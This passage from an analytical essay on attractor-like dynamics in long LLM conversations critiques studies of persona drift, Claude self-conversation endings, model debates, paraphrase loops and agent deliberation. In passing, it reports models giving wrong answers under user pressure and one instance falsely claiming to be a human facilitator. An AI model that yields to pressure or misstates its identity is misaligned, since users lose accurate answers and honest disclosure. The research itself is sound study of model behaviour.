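The instructions may also have lost influence as the transcript grew. This would produce the same table without any pull from the conversation, because a model that ignores its instruction writes in its default style straight away, whatever it wrote before. Removing the instruction halfway through would help separate the two explanations. If the model became polite in its next reply, the instruction alone had been keeping it sarcastic. If it stayed sarcastic for a while, its earlier replies were helping to maintain the style.

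*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies a similar case, in which an agent lost its persona instructions while the conversation still contained descriptions of the persona. In one exchange, the agent contradicted its persona and then apparently resumed speaking as it. The study tests separately whether the model is enacting the persona again after such an apparent recovery. A conversation might look normal even if the model is not, so a test of return needs an observable that differs between the two cases.

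### A restoring force that noise can imitate

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, make the most explicit claim that drift levels off and is pulled towards a plateau. At each turn t, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next tokens differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. Their measure, D(t), is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while new requests increasingly conflicted with the rules. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. The divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep growing.

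To explain the band, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

When b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. They interpret this as a restoring force and set the equilibrium at −a/b, where the expected change is zero.

Pure noise passes this test. Suppose D(t) is a constant c plus an independent random error with variance s² at every turn. The change is the next error minus the present one, so its covariance with D(t) is −s². The variance of D(t) is s², so the slope is −1, and the estimated equilibrium is c. An unusually high value is usually followed by a fall because the next value is probably closer to c, even though no force pulls the series there.

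A short random walk also has a negative slope, even though it has no level to return to. The regression compares each value with the walk's average. A big step up raises that average, so the value just before the step looks low. The opposite happens with a big step down. Econometricians know this problem from David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, who worked out how such slopes are distributed in the 1970s.

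The size of the bias is easy to calculate if many walks are pooled and each has its own intercept. Let n be the number of changes in a walk and s² the variance of a step. The products of each value's deviation from the average and the next change add up to −(n − 1)s²/2 on average, and the squared deviations add up to (n² − 1)s²/6. The slope is the ratio of the two:

b = −3/(n + 1)

Ten turns contain nine changes and give a slope of −0.30, and eight turns give −0.375. The same calculation for independent noise gives −(1 + 1/n), slightly steeper than −1. The table compares these values with the fits of Dongre and colleagues:

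| Series | Slope b | Share of variance explained | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, eight turns | −0.38 | 0.19 | no fixed level |
| Independent noise, eight turns | −1.14 | 0.57 | its average |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
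| Llama-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, close to the value expected from noise. GPT-4.1 is especially informative because it is also the reference, so it should have almost no drift for a force to correct. Its slope is still −0.96.

Taken literally, the slope of −2.44 describes an equilibrium that repels. In the fitted equation, each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b, where b is the slope, so the multiplier here is −1.44. A run that starts one unit above the equilibrium would be 1.44 below it at the next turn, then 2.1 above and then 3.0 below. More likely, the slope is this steep because the estimate rests on very little data. The reported rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce, which suggests that each line was fitted to the seven changes between eight turns.

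The fitted slopes are much steeper than the average for a random walk, so noise around a steady level is the better description. However, a slope fitted to seven points is imprecise, and measurement error would also steepen the slope for a random walk. The data support a plateau, since the divergence did not keep growing over eight to ten turns, even when the requests increasingly conflicted with the rules. A regression on undisturbed runs cannot show whether a conversation pushed away from that level would return to it.

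### What reminders show

The better evidence in *Drift No More?* comes from its tests of reminders, because the researchers intervened in the conversations. Restating the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6. The estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the text describes a consistent downward shift. The averages for the simulated customers are more convincing because they do not depend on the regression. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% in three models and raised a judge's ratings by 16 to 27%.

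For most models, the divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, and in some cases the drift then resumed. Either an attractor or a steady trend could produce this pattern, as with the simulated beginner. Only an attractor would make the divergence level off where it was before the reminder, and two reminders in ten turns leave too few turns to see whether it does.

Leins and colleagues found that reminders slowed the decline in the average symptom score but did not stop it. Even with the whole persona restated three times, the score fell from 26.3 to 13.2. Reminders of the persona, including those that asked the model to reflect on it, cut the rate of decline by 22 to 38%. Instructions about specific behaviours, given whenever the score had drifted too far, cut it by 87%.

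In the coding sessions, the effect of one reminder lasted much longer. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange saying that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences and showing it a terse answer. The average score was 2.91 out of 3 with this exchange and 1.54 without it, and the higher score stayed near the maximum for up to 100 messages. The effect of a reminder of the session's goal faded until scores were close to those without any reminder. If the drifted style were a strong attractor, the effect of the first reminder should have faded too. But that reminder practically gives the model the answer to a question about favourite programming languages, so a model that follows it will score well however the conversation would otherwise affect its style.

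A change can also persist because the text that caused it is still in the context, and so is still part of the state. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes models that gave wrong answers under pressure from a user. After an ordinary instruction to start afresh, only 37% of their answers were correct, compared with 93% after they received evidence. In five cases where the pressure had a particularly strong effect, the researchers deleted the user's pressing messages step by step. The gap from the unpressured baseline was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 without the medium and strong messages, and close to zero only when all the pressing messages were gone.

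### Pushing a persona both ways

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) contains a design that tests for return directly. The user's messages become more and more personal over seven turns and then go back to small talk, while in a matched conversation they remain small talk throughout. If Δ(t) is the difference between the model's behaviour in the two conversations at turn t, the retention ratio is

R(t) = Δ(t) / Δ(7)

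The ratio falls to 0 if the model returns to the matched conversation's level and stays near 1 if the effect of the personal messages lasts.

The matched conversation matters because a simpler criterion is easy to meet by chance. Schessl counts the turns until a measure returns to within one standard deviation of its average over the five turns before a disturbance. Independent, normally distributed noise is within one standard deviation of its true average about 68% of the time, so it would typically count as recovered within a turn or two.

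To show that a persona has an attractor, a researcher would also need to push it in both directions. This requires a simulated user whose instructions and settings stay the same, because a user who reacts differently after the disturbance could bring the persona back or keep it away. Once the score has levelled off, the researcher copies the transcript and inserts a short exchange that raises the score in some copies and one that lowers it in others. A third group of copies gets a neutral exchange of the same length. All of them then continue with the same simulated user:

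| Process | Copies pushed above the plateau | Copies pushed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor | Fall back to the level of the neutral copies | Rise back to that level |
| Slow upward trend | Stay above the neutral copies as both rise | Stay below them and later pass the old plateau |
| Random walk | Show no systematic return | Show no systematic return |
| Response to the latest message alone | Are back at the next reply | Are back at the next reply |

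Pushing the score in only one direction can mislead, because if the score is slowly rising anyway, copies pushed below the old plateau will reach it again even though nothing attracts them to it. Pushing upwards also shows whether the plateau is just the top of the scale, in which case the score cannot rise further.

Reani and colleagues already have many of the components needed to test for an attractor. They could add an effusive persona to the cold one, score both on the same empathy scale, and replace the fixed scripts with a simulated user. After fifty turns, they would remove the persona instructions and compare both groups with conversations that never had a persona instruction. If the earlier replies sustain each style for a while and both groups' scores then approach the default level, one from above and one from below, that would be good evidence of an attractor.

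## Two copies of a model in conversation

In most studies of persona drift, a script or a simulated user supplies half of the conversation. When two copies of a model talk to each other, they receive no outside input after the opening, so the conversation's long-run behaviour depends only on the model and the software. The best-known result comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model.

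### The "spiritual bliss" runs

Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

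Ko and Geiping write that Claude instances go through the whole progression in more than 90% of self-conversations, but Anthropic gives 90 to 100% only for the philosophical talk and says that "most" reach the spiritual ending. The philosophical stage is weak evidence of convergence, because the conversations practically start there. In both openings printed in the card, the first message already brings up the experience of being an AI.

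In a set of 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "dance" in 99%, each more than 50 times on average. Such specific shared vocabulary is good evidence that the conversations had similar content. But the counts cover whole transcripts, so we can't tell from them when the words appeared or how long the last stage continued.

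The averages can also be misleading. A spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, but five in six conversations contained none, and a single conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total across all 200.

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence. The "bliss" therefore depends on the update rule as well as the model, since most conversations would end before reaching it if the rule allowed the model to stop.

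The card's best evidence of convergence comes from a different set of tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations entered the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in Buddhist phrases. Very different openings can therefore lead to the same state, although most of the conversations did not reach it within the 50 turns.

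Whether the other conversations would eventually have entered the state depends on why they hadn't done so within 50 turns. If every conversation had the same small chance of entering it at each turn, the share would rise from 13% after 50 turns to about 75% after 500. If most of the tasks lay outside the basin of attraction, the share would stay near 13% however long the conversations ran. Reporting when each conversation entered the state would help to distinguish these cases, because a constant chance per turn would produce entries throughout the 50 turns.

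### Later models end differently

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context." Both the topics and the endings differed between models:

| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, in 32% of conversations |
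| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mainly about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. The bliss ending no longer appeared in the 4.5 generation or later ones. If none of a model's 200 conversations end this way, its true rate is very probably below 1.5%.

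Because the set-up was the same for every model, the open-ended instruction alone cannot explain the bliss. The description that fitted Claude Opus 4 in 2025 no longer fitted models that Anthropic released within about a year, so a claim about an attractor should name the exact model. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list no section on self-conversation.

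### A catalogue of endings and its software

The climbing conversation between two instances of GPT-5.2 comes from a February 2026 online catalogue that covers models from many companies, with five openings per model and 30 turns per conversation. GPT-5.2 tended to end up designing protocols and procedures, while Grok drifted into word salad and farewells that never finished. The final versions of OLMo, an open model, had no distinctive ending that recurred across openings.

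Five runs per model are enough to suggest a pattern but too few to measure how often it occurs. Even if all five end the same way, the true rate could be as low as about 55%. The five openings also differed little, since all were variations on an invitation to discuss anything.

Two further experiments with GPT-5.2 varied the opening more. In the first, the author banned protocols, frameworks, numbered versions and similar habits, but by turn 22 the model was offering a branching decision procedure anyway. In three runs that combined the ban with a request to talk about climbing, the opening still determined the topic after 30 turns, but the model analysed climbing in the same technical, cause-and-effect style.

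In one run with Claude Opus 4.5, the two instances said goodbye and exchanged several empty messages. Then one remarked that the silence had become a loop, and they said goodbye again. If the experiment had stopped during the empty messages, the conversation would have appeared to end in silence.

According to the catalogue's author, every model received the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". But one reader noticed that the Opus 4.5 instances seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs, and suspected that those runs had used a different prompt, which was in the published code but disabled. If so, the talk about AI consciousness might partly be a response to that prompt. A researcher can check this by saving the exact input to each model call.

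The other problem concerned the instance that claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. Its message began with the label that, as the reader understood it, opens a human's turn in Anthropic's chat format. The model had probably continued the transcript as the user instead of writing its own turn. That would be a formatting failure, and its frequency would depend on how the software marks the end of a message. Changing the labels while keeping the model and the conversation's opening fixed would test this.

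### Why conversations might end this way

Ko and Geiping summarise an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which small biases grow because each instance replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner. If every reply were 5% warmer than the one before, thirty replies would make the conversation 4.3 times as warm. This explains how a slight preference could produce an extreme ending, but amplification alone has no level at which it settles, so the warmth would stop growing only when the model ran out of warmer things to write. If the explanation is right, a slightly cool opening should also become cooler, which is easy to test.

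Amplification doesn't seem to be general. When Ko and Geiping had two instances of the same model discuss a controversial topic without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support rather than the instances pushing each other towards ever more extreme positions.

Training clearly affects the endings, as shown by repeating the catalogue's experiment with intermediate versions of OLMo. At one point in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example conversations, all five runs fell into an exact two-message cycle. Late in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, four of the five ended in brief meditative messages such as "Just being. Together." The character a model gets from training therefore matters, even when nobody trains it for a particular ending. Anthropic reports that the bliss state emerged without intentional training for it.

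A third possible cause is the form of the conversation. The two polite assistants have no task, and the software requires each to answer the other's goodbye. Claude Opus 4's early exits and Mythos Preview's circular farewells support this explanation.

A conversation can collapse into tiny messages without two copies of a model amplifying each other's tone. Anthropic had a user send Mythos Preview only "hi", over and over. After about seven turns the model usually began an elaborate story or game, which it expanded over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi". The user's repeated "hi" could not have intensified the model's tone, but the model's own earlier replies were still in the transcript and may have contributed to the collapse.

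### Debates between copies

Ko and Geiping provide the most detailed measurements. They had two model instances debate 20 subjects, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one supporting a proposition and the other opposing it. The instances were either the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Seven models took part in the main comparison, and an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, had only ten-turn conversations with itself.

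The researchers converted every reply into a 384-dimensional text embedding, subtracted the average embedding for its topic, and compared the final replies of different models. In two-dimensional plots, the models' average paths started together, separated and finished in different regions. The same pattern appeared when both instances had a neutral role, so the assigned disagreement did not create it. For selected models, three repeated runs also ended in similar regions.

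### A separation score that cannot fail

To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping use a basin separation score. For model A, they find the rival model B whose endpoints are closest on average, and calculate

S = (average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B) / W_A

where W_A is the spread of A's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their own centre. They interpret a score above 1 as evidence that the nearest rival is farther away than the model's own spread.

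The numerator always contains that spread. The difference between an endpoint a and an endpoint b has three parts:

a − b = (a − centre of A) + (centre of A − centre of B) − (b − centre of B)

When we square this and average over all pairs, the products of different parts cancel, because deviations from a centre average to zero. With D for the distance between the two centres, the average is W_A + W_B + D², and the score is

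S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

The score therefore cannot fall below 1. If two models had identical clusters, D would be 0 and W_B would equal W_A, so both would score 2. A broad cluster can score 1.1 if the other model's cluster has the same centre and a tenth of the spread. The eight reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. They all exceed 1, but this is not evidence of separate basins.

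The appendix adds a centroid score, which uses the distance from B's endpoints to A's centre. It equals S − 1 by the same algebra, and the reported values match this in every row. It is a more informative way to write the result because identical clusters score 1, but it isn't an independent check.

### What the endpoints still show

The scores can still be useful, because the appendix also gives each model's spread. Rearranging the formula gives the squared distance between the centres:

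D² = (S − 1) · W_A − W_B

A fairer measure of separation compares D² with W_A + W_B, which is the average squared distance between two endpoints of the same model, averaged over the two models:

| Model | Reported score S | Nearest rival | Spread | D² | D² / (W_A + W_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | GPT-4o mini | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | Gemini Flash | 0.138 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
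| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | Gemini Flash | 0.300 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | Gemini Flash | 0.143 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | Gemini Flash | 0.574 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | Gemini Flash | 0.384 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | Gemini Flash | 0.312 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | Gemini Flash | 0.375 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's nearest rival. The calculation gives the same distance between them whichever model it starts from, which confirms the algebra. Their scores differ by a factor of two only because Gemini's endpoints are more tightly clustered. Gemini is the nearest rival of every other model partly because this tight clustering makes it look closer.

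With one endpoint for each of 20 topics, chance differences between the centres would give a ratio of about 0.05. All the ratios are at least five times that, so the models' endpoints differ on average, though they may overlap. At a ratio of 0.3, endpoints from two different models are only 30% farther apart, in squared distance, than endpoints from the same model. A classifier might still tell the models apart, because the differences could be concentrated in a few of the 384 dimensions.

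For each model, Ko and Geiping report an F-ratio, the variance between the models' centres divided by that model's own spread. It ranges from 0.51 to 4.10 and is below 1 for five of the eight models. They acknowledge that this doesn't show uniformly tight clusters. A value below 1 can still reflect a real difference between models, because chance alone would give about 0.05 here.

The F-ratios may also be too high. They use a reported variance between models of 0.29, but for the eight models in the table it can be at most 0.17. That is the average squared distance of the centres from Gemini's centre, and their average squared distance from their common mean cannot be larger. The reported variance may include models that are missing from the table. If it is meant to describe only these eight, every F-ratio is at least 70% too high. The distances between pairs of centres don't depend on this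 variance, so they are safer evidence.

The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well endpoints clustered in two dimensions. The score is near 1 for compact, separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.066 when they grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The negative value is unsurprising because they had already subtracted each topic's average.

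### House style or a changing conversation

A fixed writing style would also put each model's endpoints in its own region. If style were the cause, though, the models would differ by the same amount from their first replies onward. In the plots, the paths start together and separate over the turns, which seems to count against this explanation.

Part of that separation may come from the way it is measured. The spread across topics at turn 1 is 0.3132 for six of the eight models. Different models are unlikely to produce the same value with their own replies, so the first point is probably the neutral opening message that their runs share. If so, even a model with a completely fixed style would start at that common point and move away from it. Measuring separation from the first generated reply onwards would avoid this.

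Trends in the replies over a conversation are better evidence, because a style that never changes cannot produce them. Another model judged what each message contributed to the argument. For Claude Haiku, comments about the conversation itself rose from 6.5% in the first three turns to 48% in the last three. For GPT-4o mini, social filler such as thanks and transitions rose from 1.5% to 51%. Across all the conversations, agreement increased and rebuttals became rarer.

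Repetition increased as well. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between successive turns that runs from 0 to 1, levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but reached only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Embedding similarity, which measures closeness in meaning, stayed flat or fell in several cases, so whether a conversation appears to have settled depends on which measure is used.

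None of this shows that all the openings led to the same place. Ko and Geiping compare the spread across the 20 topics at the first and last turns, which could test for convergence. The spread fell by 13 to 40% for three models and rose for the other five, but the subtraction of topic averages makes both results hard to interpret.

The subtraction can hide convergence between topics or even make it look like divergence. If identical farewells make up the last quarter of the replies on each topic, subtraction leaves the first replies with a quarter of the original differences between topics and gives the farewells three quarters of them. The squared spread then appears to grow ninefold, although the conversations have become identical.

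Measuring distances without the subtraction would avoid this problem, and a no-feedback control would help show whether the trends in the replies depend on the accumulated debate.

### What mixed pairs add

A model with a fixed style would write the same way to any partner. To test for influence, Ko and Geiping draw a line from a model's own self-play endpoint to its partner's on the same topic, and measure how far along this line the model finishes in mixed play. This fraction, which they call partnerward pull, is 0 if the model stays at its own endpoint and 1 if it reaches its partner's. Average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

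A model that ignores its partner would still score above 0, because its self-play endpoint is one noisy sample of where it might finish, and a new run would end somewhere else. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three independent samples from the same cluster are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. If two of them are the self-play endpoints and the third is the mixed-play endpoint, the third lies beside the middle of the line between the other two. Its pull is about 0.5, and its distance from the line is about 0.87 of the line's length.

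The reported averages for Grok are 0.52 and 0.89, very close to those of three random points. More generally, if model A ignores its partner, its expected pull is about

N_A / (N_A + N_B + D²)

where N is the variation between repeated runs of one model on one topic, and D is now the distance between the two models' average endpoints on that topic. A pull between 0 and 1 is therefore no evidence of influence on its own. The researchers compare the sideways distance with a baseline of self-play endpoints from other topics, and find that it is only 9% larger than the baseline. The pull needs a baseline too, which could come from a second self-play run on the same topic.

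This objection does not overturn the finding that Haiku influences Gemini Flash. Gemini's pull towards Haiku exceeded Haiku's pull towards Gemini by 0.48. Gemini's endpoints vary so little that noise could account for a pull of only about 0.1 in this pairing. Noise would also make the more variable model look easier to influence, and Haiku's endpoints vary about four times as much as Gemini's, so this bias would favor the opposite result.

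The distance between the two models' endpoints was on average 23.6% smaller in mixed play than in self-play. This comparison avoids the bias because it uses two new endpoints. But the mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from different ones. Two speakers who have just discussed the same detail will sound more alike even if neither has adopted the other's style. Comparing speakers from separate runs of the same pair would remove that effect.

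The judge's scores are the clearest evidence that models influence each other. Models devoted 15 percentage points more of their messages to comments about the conversation when they debated Haiku than they did in self-play. In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to analyse the exchange in the same way. A model's style is thus partly a response to its partner, and self-play can reinforce that style because the partner has the same habits.

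### Which claims the studies reach

| Evidence | Similar endings | Convergence | Persistence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 card | Well supported for open-ended prompts | Partial, from the 13% in task-based tests | No count of departures | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview card | Well supported, with other models for comparison | Not tested, since all openings were alike | No count of departures | Not tested |
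| February 2026 catalogue | Suggestive, from five runs per model | Mixed, since some climbing conversations stayed on topic | One visible departure from silence | Not tested |
| Ko and Geiping | Supported for average endpoints, not for separate basins | Unclear because of the topic subtraction | Repetition levels off in some models, but runs stop at turn 20 | Not tested |

None of these studies estimates a dimension or a rate of separation, so they can't support a claim of low dimension or chaos. The missing evidence on persistence would be the easiest to collect, because researchers could continue the runs, which lasted only 20 to 50 turns, and count how often the conversations leave the suspected attractor.

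Researchers could use mixed pairs to test whether a conversation returns to its earlier pattern after a disturbance. They would let two instances of Gemini settle into mutual praise, then make two groups of copies of the conversation. In the first group, Haiku would replace one of the instances for three turns before Gemini resumed. In the second, another Gemini instance would take over for the same three turns. If the praise weakened in the Haiku group and later returned to the level of the second group, while Haiku's messages were still in the transcript, self-conversation would meet the definition's requirement of return, which nobody has yet tested.

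## Agent loops and repeated rewriting

When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own latest version of a text, each new version replaces the previous one. The loop's full state can therefore repeat exactly, unlike that of a growing transcript, which makes repeated paraphrasing the cleanest setting in which to look for an attractor.

### A cycle of two paraphrases

Wang and colleagues had eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. They compared versions by edit distance d, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score compares each version T(i) with the one two steps earlier:

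τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone does not establish a cycle. The better evidence is the checkerboard pattern in a grid of the distances between all pairs of versions, similar to a recurrence plot. The pattern appears because each version is closest to those an even number of steps away.

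One of their examples is a paragraph in praise of Australia. The wording cycled, with "fair compensation" and people who "demonstrate their abilities" in the odd-numbered versions, and "fair pay" and people who "showcase their talents" in the even-numbered ones. Over the same seven rounds, the meaning drifted, as Australia went from "the best country in the world" to "one of the most remarkable places on Earth".

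Periodicity is a sharper prediction than similarity because fewer processes produce it:

| Process | Versions one step apart | Two steps apart | Three steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent paraphrases of the original | Different | Equally different | Equally different |
| Steady drift | Slightly different | More different | Even more different |
| Text that has stopped changing | Identical | Identical | Identical |
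| Two-step cycle | Different | Nearly identical | Different |
| Three-step cycle | Different | Different | Nearly identical |

Similarity alone proves little, since the paraphrases in Kaplanski's no-feedback control were even more alike than those in the loop.

The two-step cycle probably occurs because the model, asked for new wording, avoids repeating the current version and returns to the previous one, which is already a good paraphrase of it. If so, ruling out the previous version as well should lengthen the cycle. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and required a text different from both, the cycle had three steps.

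The two-step cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, alternated between four models, or raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. But their standard procedure generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. If the most probable version had a 20% chance of appearing in each independent draw, it would be among the ten candidates, and therefore kept, 89% of the time. When the researchers chose a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened.

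Translating back and forth between English and Chinese also produced high scores. In this task the program alternates between two instructions, so a period of two is built in.

To disturb the cycle, they edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The loop therefore keeps cycling under small disturbances, but it may move to a nearby pair of texts rather than return to the original pair. A frictionless pendulum similarly keeps swinging after a push, but with a different width. A researcher could test this by editing a text once, continuing the loop from both the edited and unedited copies, and checking whether they end in the same pair.

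### When every text is its own resting place

Tacheny ran a paraphrase loop and a negation loop for 50 steps each, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations."

His clusters are stretches of steps whose texts stay close to a common centre, which he calls an attractor. Here he required a calibrated similarity of at least 0.8 between neighbouring texts, tried three limits on how far a text may lie from the centre (dispersion), and allowed up to two violations in a row (patience). A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, and exploratory if it keeps moving without finding a stable one. By these definitions, paraphrasing was contractive and negation was exploratory.

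Almost anything that stays the same meets this definition. A program that returned its input unchanged would form a perfect cluster around every starting text, but no text would attract any other, and any edit to a text would remain. An instruction to preserve the meaning exactly comes close to such a program, so a thousand sentences with different meanings could produce a thousand "attractors".

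With the loosest dispersion limit, a single cluster covers steps 0 to 50. The starting sentence is already inside it, so the run did not approach the cluster from elsewhere. Testing for attraction takes at least two starting texts and a measure such as

c(t) = (distance between the two runs at step t) / (distance between them at step 0)

If the starting texts converge on the same region, c falls to about the level that sampling alone produces between repeated runs from one text, and if each text stays near its own meaning, c stays well above that level. Tacheny could not calculate c from a single starting sentence.

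The run gives mixed evidence of settling. Tacheny reports that dispersion decreases steadily from cluster to cluster at every setting, but with the strictest limit the five clusters have dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080. The sentence also grew from 11 words to 27, and "generations" became "time and geography" and finally "time zones".

The definition can also miss cycles. Because neighbouring texts in a cluster must be similar, a loop that alternated forever between a claim and its opposite would have no clusters and would count as exploratory. Tacheny compares each negated text with the previous one and with the start, but a two-step cycle would show up only in a comparison with the text two steps earlier.

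His paraphrase run contains a hint of such a cycle. From step 3 to step 13, the text alternates between music bridging cultural divides (odd steps) and music transcending cultural boundaries (even steps). This resembles the cycle that Wang and colleagues found, although his run did not use their rule of keeping the most probable of ten candidates. The alternation involves only one phrase in one run, and it broke at step 14.

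### The telephone game

Different starting texts are central to the experiments of Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, with five chains per text, for each of six models and three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line across the chains:

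final value = I + s · initial value

Differences between starting values persist in full if s is 1 and disappear if s is 0. The researchers define an attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as I/(1 − s), the value that the line maps to itself. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, because s was always between −1 and 1.

This method correctly gives a random walk a strength of about zero, but it assumes that the next 50 steps would have the same effect as the first 50. Suppose the first rewrite turns human prose into model prose and halves the differences between texts, and later rewrites preserve what is left. Then s is 0.5, and the formula predicts that the differences will eventually vanish, although they would stay at half their original size. Perez and colleagues checked predictions based on the first ten steps against the results at step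 50, and judged by eye that the method worked. Fitting the line from step 10 to step 50 would exclude the initial jump.

Describing an attractor by a single position can also be misleading. For two of the Llama models, the final distribution of positivity scores had two peaks, and the calculated attractor could lie between them, where there were few texts. Toxicity scores clustered near zero, the bottom of the scale.

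Perez and colleagues' comparison between tasks is more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest, so paraphrasing, Tacheny's example of a contractive loop, did the least to bring different starting texts together. The two findings are compatible because Tacheny measured movement within one run, whereas Perez and colleagues measured how much of the difference between starting texts remained.

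### Hidden anchors in group decisions

While Shimao and colleagues studied how far repeated runs of a committee diverge, Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, modelled where a group's opinions go. Three instances of a model assigned probabilities to possible diagnoses, then revised them over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In the proposed model, two forces pull on each opinion x:

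x(t+1) = x(t) + α · (neighbour's opinion − x(t)) + β · (b − x(t))

The anchor b is a fixed opinion that the researchers cannot observe and must estimate. Without the second force, this is the DeGroot model, in which people move towards their neighbours' opinions. If b is the agent's own initial opinion, the model is the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In both older models, opinions stay within the range of the group's initial opinions, but in real runs some opinions left that range. In one run about a patient with COVID, the probability of that diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's initial value.

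The researchers fitted each model to some runs and predicted the changes in another run of the same case. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average change:

| Language model | Hidden anchor, runs used for fitting | Hidden anchor, new run | DeGroot, new run | Friedkin–Johnsen, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
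| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The good fit in the second column is unsurprising, because the anchors contain 126 numbers (42 possible diseases for each of three agents) and each run has only five rounds of changes. On new runs, the hidden anchor clearly helped only for Llama. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge this and call the effect close to a single-model phenomenon.

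The strength of the pull, β, averaged 0.34 to 0.36 for all three models, but this is not evidence of an anchor because β is subject to the same bias as the estimate of the restoring force in *Drift No More?*. Fitting β to single random walks of five changes each, with no anchor, would give about 0.5 on average.

Llama's result on new runs avoids this problem, but those runs used the same ten patient cases and began with the model's own first answers, so the anchor may only reflect where Llama usually ends up on a given case. A stronger test would be to start some agents with more confidence than the anchor implies and check whether they become less confident. Asking a lone agent to reconsider its answer five times would show whether the group has any effect.

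### Agents that repeat an action

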